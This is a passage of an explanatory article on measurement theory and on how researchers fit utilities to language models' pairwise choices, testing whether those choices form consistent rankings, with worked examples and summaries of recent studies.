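# Can the preferences of language models be measured on a meaningful scale?

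## What does it take for a number to measure a preference?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs. To study what these models prefer, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology and economics. They describe two states of the world, make the model choose one, and repeat this with many other pairs. They then assign each state a number so that the numbers reproduce the choices as well as possible. Economists call these numbers utilities. In measurement theory, mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers study when numbers can represent qualities such as length, loudness or desirability, and therefore how much we can conclude from the size of a utility.

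In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models and calculated "exchange rates" between human lives in different countries. They reported that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, was willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Saying that the model "values a Japanese life ten times as highly as an American one" assumes that this ten works like the ten in "ten metres", which is ten times one metre. Not all scales work that way. 10 °C is not ten times as hot as 1 °C. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, talc is 1 and diamond is 10, but mineralogists could have given diamond a 50 without losing any information.

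A more modest reading is that ten American lives and one Japanese life only tie in the model's ranking. A tie doesn't show how valuable either side is, but it does require that the choices form a ranking and that the tie remain stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) found that exchange rates shift by a median factor of 2.47 when the same choices appear in different writing tasks.

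### Objects, relations and numbers

The usual framework for such questions is the representational theory of measurement. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes start from an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the relations an experimenter observes among them. In an experiment on loudness, the objects are sounds, and the relation holds between two sounds when a listener judges the first to be louder. The structure leaves out everything else about the experiment. For a language model, the objects are outcomes, meaning described states of the world such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the relation holds between two outcomes when the model picks the first over the second.

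In this framework, measuring means assigning numbers to objects so that a familiar relation among the numbers mirrors the observed relation among the objects. The theorist must then prove two theorems. The *representation theorem* states that such an assignment exists if the observations obey certain axioms. The *uniqueness theorem* states how far the numbers can change and still mirror the same observations.

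Length is the textbook case. Two rods can be ordered by laying them side by side to see which reaches further, and joined into a longer rod by laying them end to end. A scale of length is a function f that gives the further-reaching rod the larger number and gives two joined rods the sum of their numbers: f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y), where ∘ means "joined end to end". The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1887 that such a function exists under plausible physical assumptions, and the mathematician Otto Hölder improved the theory in 1901, as Narens and Luce recount in *Measurement* (1986). Hölder required, among other things, that the comparisons be transitive, that the way three rods are grouped when joined make no difference, and that enough copies of any short rod reach further than any long one. Most of his axioms must hold for an additive scale to exist. These axioms can be tested,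 and a set of rods that violated one of them would have no lengths in the ordinary sense.

Any two scales of length differ only by a constant multiplier, such as the 2.54 that converts inches to centimetres, so choosing a unit determines the whole scale. If a rod is 1 inch long, n copies laid end to end must be n inches long, because lengths add. The same rod is 2.54 centimetres long, so the n copies must be 2.54n centimetres long. A rod that does not match a whole number of copies falls between two such counts, and shorter unit rods narrow the gap as far as one likes, so the same multiplier applies to every length. The ratio of two lengths is therefore the same in every unit, which is why such a scale is called a *ratio scale*.

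Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures form an *interval scale*. Converting a Celsius reading C to Fahrenheit, 9C/5 + 32, changes both the size of the unit and the position of zero, and neither zero marks an absence of heat. Kelvin temperatures start from absolute zero, so they form a ratio scale.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1946 to sort scales by the transformations they tolerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates his types with examples like these:

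| Scale | Permitted transformation | What carries information | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | Mohs hardness |
| Interval | x → rx + s, with r > 0 | order and comparisons of differences | °C, °F |
| Ratio | x → rx, with r > 0 | the above and ratios | length, mass, kelvin |
| Absolute | none | the number itself | counts, probabilities |

Stevens was arguing against the physicist Norman Campbell, who held that all measurement rests on an operation like laying rods end to end, and that psychology has no such operation. In 1940 a majority of a commission of the British Association for the Advancement of Science took Campbell's side on psychology. Preferences look vulnerable to the same argument, because the values of two outcomes don't always add up when the outcomes are combined. A left shoe and a right shoe are each worth little alone but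 more as a pair. Stevens replied that addition matters less than how freely the numbers can be changed without losing what they represent, which determines the type of scale. In Narens and Luce's view, he saw the importance of scale type more clearly than anyone else at the time but trusted his own scales too readily. Establishing a scale's type takes explicit axioms about the procedure behind the numbers, not intuition. Other theorists supplied such axioms for several structures with no end-to-end operation, including choices between gambles.

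Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the theorems. Heilmann (2015), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, grants that the theory has drawn wide criticism as an account of measurement, and proposes treating it as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations numbers can represent. Rizza (2025) objects that recent readings, including Heilmann's, separate the theory from the scientific work that motivated it. The theorems hold on either view. They show that if observations fit a certain pattern, numbers of a certain kind can represent them. They don't show whether the pattern comes from some inner quantity in the thing observed.

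### Meaningful statements

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, compared two claims about the sun's mass. The claim that it is greater than 10⁶ can't be judged true or false without a unit, but the claim that it is at least ten times the earth's mass is true in any unit. Generalizing from such cases, Suppes called a statement about measured numbers *meaningful* if its truth value stays the same under every permitted transformation of the scale.

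Suppose a thermometer reads 10 °C in the morning, 20 °C at noon and 25 °C at three o'clock. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 77. The statement "noon was warmer than the morning" is true on both scales and stays true whatever unit and zero point we choose, so it is meaningful.

"The temperature rose twice as much before noon as after it" also passes. The rises are 10 and 5 degrees in Celsius, 18 and 9 in Fahrenheit. In general the added constant s disappears when one reading is subtracted from another, and the multiplier r disappears when one difference is divided by the other:

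[(rx + s) − (ry + s)] / [(ry + s) − (rz + s)] = (x − y) / (y − z).

If the temperature was 10°C in the morning and 20°C at noon, it isn't meaningful to say that noon was twice as warm. The ratio is 2 in Celsius but 1.36 in Fahrenheit, and nothing about the weather makes either figure the right one. On the Kelvin scale, where ratios are meaningful, noon was about 1.04 times as warm.

A meaningful statement can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* reproduces a 1985 passage in which Roberts gives the example of a man who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. The claim is meaningful because changing the unit of weight doesn't change whether it is true, and it is false in every unit.

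The definition has two difficulties. Suppes showed that a true, meaningful statement can entail a meaningless one. "Every number greater than 2 is greater than 1" involves no units, yet it entails "if this object's mass is greater than 2, then it is greater than 1", and both halves of that sentence need a unit. Narens and Luce add that nobody has settled exactly when invariance is an adequate test. Neither difficulty affects the simple comparisons of order, gaps and ratios that people make with utilities.

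### What a ranking supports

The simplest structure that preferences can have is a ranking. Someone's choices among a finite set of options form a ranking if they meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, the chooser prefers one or the two are exactly equal in value. *Transitivity* requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Two options are exactly equal only if every option that beats one also beats the other, and every option that loses to one also loses to the other.

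Under these conditions a utility function exists, and one can find it by counting. Let u(x) be the number of options that x beats.

- Suppose x beats y. By transitivity x also beats everything that y beats. It beats y as well, and y does not beat itself, so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1.
- Suppose x and y are exactly equal. Then they beat the same options, and u(x) = u(y).

Completeness leaves only one other case, that y beats x, and the same reasoning then gives u(y) > u(x). So u(x) > u(y) exactly when x beats y, which is the condition for u to be a utility function. A league table ranks teams in the same way if the season has no upsets or circular results.

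Any other numbers in the same order, such as the counts doubled or cubed, represent the choices just as well as the counts do. Conversely, Suppes notes that an increasing transformation connects any two assignments that preserve the order. Mazeika and colleagues state this uniqueness result in the background to their experiments. Utilities based on a ranking alone therefore form an ordinal scale.

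A ranking of options doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose a model picks a ten percent fall in global poverty (C) over a pet parrot (B), B over a kayak for itself (A), and C over A. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C fit these choices, and so do 1, 2 and 100. With the first set, C leads B by as much as B leads A, and C seems worth three times as much as A. With the second, C leads B by 98 times as much as B leads A, and C seems worth a hundred times as much as A. The mean of A and C also changes, from 2, which equals B, to 50.5, which is far above it. If someone averages ordinal utilities over one category of outcomes and compares the result with another category, the comparison therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

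In an example from Suppes, a psychologist has a test whose scores only rank children by ability, and divides each score by the child's age to compare them. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the quotients are about 0.43 and 0.58, and the older child comes out ahead. But the younger child's score could just as well have been 6, since that gives the same ranking. The younger child's quotient would then be about 0.86, higher than the older child's.

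### "Preference" in a language model

Applying any of this to a language model takes some care, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) attributes this variation to the way a model generates text. A model writes one *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them.

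A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Suppose the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by 1 and no other token has a real chance. The model then answers "A" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the top-scoring answer every time, so repeated sampling recovers only the ranking of the options and not the difference between their scores.

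Researchers therefore ask each question several times. They also vary which option comes first, because position alone can affect the answer. On the simplest definition, a model *prefers* A to B if it picks A in more than half of these trials.

"Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another, and assumes nothing about feelings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 20 models chose between tasks and then performed the ones they chose, uses the word this way to leave aside whether the models are conscious or feel pleasure. The theorems require only such a disposition, so the counting proof would also apply to a coin-sorting machine whose choices were complete and transitive.

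A model can fail to have a preference even in this thin sense. If it always picks the option listed first, it has a disposition to choose the first position but none to choose A over B. Mazeika and colleagues draw from the consistency they found the much stronger conclusion that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. That is a claim about what produces the choices, and a representation theorem alone cannot establish it.

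### Getting beyond a ranking

Observing which option wins can show that C beats B and B beats A, but to learn more, a researcher has to observe something else. Each new kind of observation can rule out some of the transformations that an ordinal scale permits. Three kinds have a long history, and a researcher could use any of them to choose between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 as the values of A, B and C.

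*Choice frequencies* are the oldest of these in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone modeled each comparison as one between two quantities that vary at random, so choosing one option only slightly more often than another suggests a small gap in value. If the amount of random variation is the same throughout and a model picks C over B exactly as often as it picks B over A, the two gaps are equal, which rules out the values 1, 2 and 100 for A, B and C. This argument assumes that equal frequencies mean equal gaps. Luce and Suppes criticize Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, for a similar step, because he counted barely noticeable differences between sensations as equal units without any evidence that they were equal.

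John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought gambles into the theory in 1947, with axioms under which the utility of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a chooser obeys those axioms and finds B exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between the utilities of A and C. Comparisons like this one place utilities on an interval scale.

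In *direct judgements of amount*, the researcher asks how much better one option is than another, or whether the step from A to B is bigger than the step from B to C, without involving chance. Such comparisons also have axioms. One requires that if the step from A to B is at least as large as the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is at least as large as the step from E to F, then the step from A to C is at least as large as the step from D to F. Judgements that satisfy all the axioms again yield an interval scale. Asking people directly for numbers is harder to justify. Stevens did this for loudness and other sensations and assumed that the answers formed ratio scales, an assumption that Narens and Luce call extremely difficult to defend.

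An interval scale doesn't supply the zero that "ten times as valuable" requires. Luce and Suppes describe a theory of gambles in which "no change from the status quo" is the zero, with gains on one side and losses on the other. Applied to the lives in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment, the ratio would compare the step from no change to one Japanese life saved with the step from no change to one American life saved. An interval scale is enough to make this ratio meaningful because it compares differences, as with the two rises in temperature.

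## How are a language model's choices turned into utilities?

Most researchers who report utilities for language models either copy or dispute the procedure in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues. The paper fits a version of Thurstone's 1927 model to choice frequencies.

### The questions

Each prompt presents two options as observations about the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with the single letter A or B. Psychologists and economists call this a *forced choice*, because the model cannot answer "neither" or "equal".

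The options come from a list of 500 outcomes. Some concern the model itself, such as receiving a horse, becoming Google's Chief Technology Officer, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. Others concern the wider world, such as a US government shutdown, a new species in the Amazon, Japan granting citizenship to some AIs, or an asteroid that devastates the planet.

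Mazeika and colleagues ask the model to choose between each selected pair of options, x and y, 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order. They treat the share of answers that favor x as the probability that the model prefers x to y. If a model picks x nine times when x comes first and seven times when it comes second, that probability is 16/20, or 80%. If the model always answers "A", the label for the first option, it picks x and y ten times each. The pair then counts as 50–50, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

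Twenty answers give only a coarse measure of how often a model picks an option. The share can change only in steps of five percentage points, and if the model answered by flipping a fair coin, the observed share would differ from 50% by about nine points on average. But Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more answers barely changed the utilities.

### The Thurstonian model

One fixed number per outcome can reproduce a ranking, but it can't reproduce a model that picks x over y only 80% of the time. In a *random utility model*, each option's utility varies from one choice to the next, and the option with the higher utility at that moment wins. The *Thurstonian model* is a random utility model that draws each utility from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

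U(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ²(x)).

Researchers report μ(x), the mean of the draws for outcome x, as the utility of x. The variance σ²(x) describes how widely the draws spread around that mean.

The model picks x over y when U(x) − U(y) is above zero. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two draws are independent. Their difference then also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), because the variances of independent quantities add up. A normal quantity with mean m and standard deviation s is above zero with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. This gives the formula

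P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where x ≻ y means that the model picks x over y. Two outcomes with equal means split the choices 50–50. If the means differ by one standard deviation of the difference, the better outcome wins 84% of the time, and if they differ by two, it wins 98% of the time.

The formula assumes that each option has a single underlying score and that the noise around one score is independent of the noise around another. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) find both assumptions throughout earlier work and propose replacing the single score with several. The noise might not be independent either. If a model sometimes answers as a person who enjoys possessions and sometimes as a program with no use for them, the utilities of a kayak and a horse would rise and fall together, and their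 difference would vary less than the formula implies.

### A fit by hand

Suppose a model picks a pet parrot over a kayak in 12 of 20 answers, a ten percent fall in global poverty over the parrot in 15, and the fall in poverty over the kayak in 17. For simplicity, we assume every outcome has a variance of ½, so the square root in the formula equals 1. This equal-variance case is classically called the Thurstone–Mosteller model (*Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, 2026). Each frequency then gives the gap between two means. The model picks the parrot over the kayak 60% of the time, and Φ(0.25) is about 60%, so the gap between their means is about 0.25.

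| Comparison | Observed | Gap implied by this pair alone | Fitted gap | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot over kayak | 60% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 61% |
| Fall in poverty over parrot | 75% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 76% |
| Fall in poverty over kayak | 85% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 84% |

The first two gaps should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.92 and the third is 1.04, so no set of three means reproduces all the frequencies exactly. A least-squares fit to the gaps spreads the mismatch of 0.12 evenly, adding 0.04 to each of the short gaps and subtracting 0.04 from the long one. The predicted frequencies are within about one percentage point of the observed ones.

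The formula uses only the differences between means, so we can put zero anywhere. If we make the three means average zero, the utilities are −0.43 for the kayak, −0.14 for the parrot and 0.57 for the fall in poverty. We can also choose the unit. If we gave every outcome a variance of 2, the square root would be 2 and every gap between means would double, but the predictions would stay the same.

Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, so three outcomes have six unknowns: three means and three variances. Fixing the zero and the unit removes two, leaving four unknowns to estimate from three frequencies, so different sets of utilities can fit the same data perfectly. Some later researchers avoid the extra unknowns. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which applies the procedure to 500 concepts and 12,500 comparisons, fixes every variance at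 1 and chooses the means that make the observed choices most likely.

When a model picks the same outcome every time, we can tell that it prefers that outcome and that the gap in utility is probably large, but not how large. If the model had picked the fall in poverty over the kayak all 20 times, the implied gap would be infinite, because Φ only reaches 100% at infinity.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

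With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would take almost 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues instead limit themselves to 2N log₂N pairs for N outcomes, or 8,965 pairs for 500 outcomes, about 7% of the total. They use these to fit 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. A computer needs roughly N log₂N comparisons to sort N items, so the limit is about twice what sorting the outcomes would take if every answer were reliable.

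The researchers choose the pairs in stages:

1. They pair each outcome with two others at random, collect the answers and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs they haven't yet used, they look for those in the lowest 10% by distance between the fitted means and also in the lowest 20% by how often the two outcomes have already appeared.
3. They put up to 500 of these pairs to the model. If too few qualify, they loosen both limits, and then fill any remaining places with random pairs.
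4. They refit the utilities and go back to step 2, for 17 rounds in all.

This procedure favors near-ties and outcomes that have been compared only a few times. A near-tie is more informative because its result is harder to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian one, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two options' scores. A single answer gives information about that difference in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair that goes the same way 99 times in 100. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, says well-chosen comparisons could cut the cost of collecting human answers by 80%. Mazeika and colleagues got more accurate utilities this way than from the same number of random pairs.

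The researchers rarely compare outcomes at opposite ends of the scale directly. The fitted distance between an asteroid impact and a fall in global poverty comes mostly from chains of comparisons between closer outcomes. If the bell curve is the wrong shape for the model's choices, the errors can add up along each chain.

### How well the utilities fit

Mazeika and colleagues test the utilities on random pairs of outcomes that they left out of the fit. The *held-out accuracy* is the share of these pairs in which the model usually picks the outcome with the higher mean utility. It was 92.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered "A" or "B" at random.

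Another measure, average confidence, is the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. GPT-4o scored 90.3% and the random respondent 58.7%. The random respondent's score is above 50% because 20 random answers to a pair rarely split evenly.

Across the 2025 study's models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with a correlation of 0.76. Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4% for seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) gave GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The fitted utilities agreed with the model's usual choice in 92.79% of the pairs, but this was measured on the pairs used for fitting, not on a held-out set.

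An accuracy of 92% is strong evidence that GPT-4o's answers come close to a ranking, but it barely tests the distances between utilities. The formula predicts that the model will pick x more often than y if μ(x) is greater than μ(y), whatever the variances are, so changing the means without changing their order leaves the accuracy the same. To test the distances, a researcher would have to compare predicted and observed frequencies, for example by checking whether pairs with a predicted frequency of 70% split 70–30.

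The test pairs are also easier than most of the pairs in the fit. A random pair often contains a disaster and a pleasant surprise, and a rough ranking is enough to predict the answer. As Mazeika and colleagues argue, random answers almost never produce a good fit, so a good fit rules out pure noise. But a program that followed a simple rule, such as always picking the description with more cheerful words, would also have a very good fit.

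### What the fit shows, according to Mazeika and colleagues

Mazeika and colleagues argue that their results count against the view that AI preferences are random and that models only repeat biases from their training data. They think separate biases wouldn't arrange hundreds of unrelated outcomes into one consistent order, or become more consistent as models became more capable. They conclude that language models "have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense" and that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

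The first statement is close to a description of the data, because a utility function requires only complete and transitive choices. But Mazeika and colleagues also write that AIs are acquiring their own goals, which is a claim about what models will do when nobody is asking them to compare two outcomes. They support this claim with further evidence, including signs of the utilities in the models' internal activity and in their answers to open-ended questions.

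Mazeika and colleagues also describe a limitation in the wording of the question. Each option describes an observation, and the value of an observation depends on what the model already believes. In their example, a model that believes cancer has been cured might give a low utility to news of the cure, even if it rates a world without cancer very highly. The prompt doesn't specify a starting point, so two models may assume different ones, and their utilities would then not be perfectly comparable. The researchers say that they saw little distortion from this in practice, and that giving all models the same baseline could strengthen later comparisons.

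The same problem can arise within a single model. A two-point rise in interest rates to fight inflation is good or bad news depending on how high inflation was. The model's choices may reflect a different economy in each pair that includes this outcome, and the single mean μ(x) then averages over several states of the world.

### Other ways to get numbers

Researchers can also get numbers from a model without counting forced choices.

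*Token probabilities* can replace the 20 samples if the developer makes them available. A researcher can then see how likely the model is to answer "A" or "B" without sampling error. The researcher still needs a formula to turn these probabilities into utilities, and has to assume that the probability of a letter reflects the strength of a preference. Training a model to answer more decisively could raise the probability of a choice from 60% to 99% without changing which option it picks. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final letter may mostly reflect what it has just written.

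With *stated prices*, the researcher asks how much money the model would pay for an outcome or accept in its place. Prices have a natural zero, so one price can meaningfully be twice another. But an outcome priced at $200 is worth twice as much to the model as one priced at $100 only if every dollar is worth the same to it. The method also assumes that a model with no money treats the amount as something it would really give up.

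*Ratings* need the fewest questions. The model scores each outcome separately, say from 0 to 10, so 500 outcomes take 500 questions instead of thousands of comparisons. Averaging the scores or comparing the differences between them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, and that the model uses the scale the same way in each conversation. If the model uses the scale consistently but the steps are unequal, the ratings only rank the outcomes.

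## Do a model's choices form a single ranking?

With fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues correctly predicted GPT-4o's usual choice in 92% of held-out pairs. The other 8% could be random deviations from a single ranking, or could mean that no ranking fits. If a model's choices form a *cycle*, where it picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, no utilities can reproduce them, because the number for a would have to be higher than itself. The classic argument that cycles are irrational is the "money pump". Someone with these preferences who owns c would pay a little to swap it for b, then again to swap b for a, and again to swap a for c, and would end up with c and less money.

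### Transitivity when answers vary

Cycles are hard to identify in a model that doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose a model picks x over y 55% of the time. In a sample of 20 answers, y will still win more often than x about a quarter of the time, and one such upset can turn a ranking into an apparent cycle. Decision theorists therefore state transitivity as a condition on probabilities. Let p_ab be the probability that the model picks a over b, and suppose that p_ab and p_bc are both at least ½. There are three common versions of the condition:

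- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p_ac to be at least ½.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires p_ac to be at least as large as the smaller of p_ab and p_bc.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p_ac to be at least as large as the larger of p_ab and p_bc.

The weak version only requires the majority choices to form a ranking. The strong version also requires choices to be at least as reliable when the gap in value is larger. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is further above c than above b, so the model should pick a over c at least as often as it picks a over b. These conditions apply to any animal or machine that makes choices. For example, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses them to classify a roundworm's choices between odors.

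A chooser might also have several rankings and use a different one from one occasion to the next. Choices of this kind must satisfy the *triangle condition*:

p_ab + p_bc − p_ac ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose that p_ab and p_bc are both 0.9. Then b is above a in 10% of the rankings drawn, and c is above b in 10%. So in at least 80% of the rankings, a is above b and b is above c. All of those rankings put a above c, so p_ac must be at least 0.8. In general, p_ac must be at least p_ab + p_bc − 1, which is the triangle condition rearranged. The condition must hold however we assign the letters to the three options.

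Now suppose p_ac is only 0.6. These choices are weakly transitive, because a majority favors a over b, b over c, and a over c. They aren't strongly transitive, because 0.6 is less than 0.9. They also violate the triangle condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. So the ranking a, b, c matches every majority choice, but no way of drawing rankings at random could produce these frequencies.

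A chooser's majority choices can form a cycle even when every ranking it uses is consistent. Suppose it uses the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b equally often. Then a is above b in two of the three rankings, b is above c in two, and c is above a in two. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for groups of voters in the eighteenth century.

| p_ab | p_bc | p_ac | Weakly transitive? | Strongly transitive? | p_ab + p_bc − p_ac | Could come from several rankings? |
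|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | yes | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | no | 1.2 | no |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | no | no | 1 | yes |

With up to five options, the triangle condition guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits. With more options, further conditions must also hold.

### Cycles in the Utility Engineering data

Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones. It was about 2.5% for GPT-4o and about 33% for a random respondent.

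The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the larger models' majority choices are close to a ranking, but the rate depends heavily on which outcomes are compared. Every outcome in a cycle must win one comparison and lose another, so an asteroid impact that loses to almost everything will almost never be part of one. Many random sets of three contain an outcome like that. Sets of outcomes with similar utilities would be a harder test.

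Even a low rate of cycles can mean a large number of them. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would mean roughly 200,000 cycles. Some of these would be sampling errors, since a sample of 20 answers can easily favor the less preferred of two nearly tied outcomes.

Counting cycles also tests only the weakest version of transitivity. A model that chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6 would pass because its choices contain no cycle, though they violate stronger versions.

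### A test on moral choices

Stricter tests give less clear results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) gave Llama models experiments that psychologists designed to test transitivity in people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested five models on moral choices.

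The researchers took seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the values behind moral judgments: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used one-sentence descriptions of violations. For example, a boy setting traps for stray cats violates physical care, and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans violates loyalty. The model read two descriptions and answered "1" or "2" for the one that was morally worse.

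Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. Like Buchanan and Foster, they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the model instead of sampling answers. This works only when the model answers immediately, so all five models ran without written reasoning.

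Wasson and colleagues compared each set with three standards. A set fits one ranking if the model favors the higher-ranked violation with at least 50% probability in every pair. It fits decisively if that probability is always at least 90%. To test for a mixture of rankings, the researchers listed all 5,040 rankings of seven principles and searched by computer for weights that would reproduce the 21 probabilities.

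| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit it decisively | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 sets that fit a single ranking are far more than we would expect by chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so a respondent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time.

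However, many of the rankings depended on which description came first. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of every pair changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. In one block, with the descriptions in one order, Grok ranked swerving a car to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts. With the order reversed, it ranked that act sixth and canceling a blind date on seeing the woman as the worst. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks. DeepSeek had one such block, and the other models had none.

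Sensitivity to position can even help a model pass a test of transitivity. If researchers show seven descriptions of acts in pairs and always keep them in the same sequence, a program that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly transitive ranking. If they reverse every pair, it will produce the opposite ranking, which is also perfectly transitive. Transitive choices therefore aren't enough to show that the model was ranking the acts, and the ranking should also stay the same when the order within each pair changes.

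The 47 failures show that a mixture of rankings rarely describes these choices exactly, but it could still approximate many of them well. The researchers measured the probabilities almost exactly, so even small misses counted as failures. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking, and another 23 sets, including Llama 4's only decisive set, fit a single ranking but no mixture. This is possible because the triangle condition is hard to meet when choices are nearly certain. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92, the model is decisive in every pair, but the sum in the condition is 1.06, so the set fails.

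### How averaging can create a ranking

Averaging can change whether choices look transitive. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, and four of the five models then fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities had passed.

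A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives these probabilities in two blocks of questions:

| | p_ab | p_bc | p_ac | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a |
| Block 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | cycle: b over a, a over c, c over b |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | ranking: a, b, c |

Both blocks contain a cycle and violate the triangle condition, but their average satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model ranks a above b above c, which it did in neither block.

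Averaging sets of probabilities that each fit a ranking can also produce a cycle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and a over c are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fit the ranking a-b-c, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, which fit b-c-a. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. But if two sets each come from a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because it comes from the two mixtures combined. The mixture test therefore becomes easier to pass as researchers pool more data.

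Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artifact and write that they match none of the rankings from individual sets. Their detailed results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

Averaging makes sense when a researcher wants to know how a model treats loyalty in general, because the result shouldn't depend on a single scenario, such as an ambassador's joke. But testing only the average for transitivity doesn't justify assuming that the model's individual choices have the same structure. The averaged ranking in this experiment also has a simpler explanation. People had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, so the models may have been responding to the severity of the acts instead of the principles behind them.

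Mazeika and colleagues average less, combining only the two orders of each pair of outcomes. But they do this before counting cycles, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that the choices in either order form a ranking, or that the two rankings match.

### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters each. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

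In each task, the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in both orders, using four prompt wordings and random letters as labels. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p_ac to be at least as large as both p_ab and p_bc. For every three items, the researchers measured how far p_ac fell below the larger of the two, then averaged these shortfalls.

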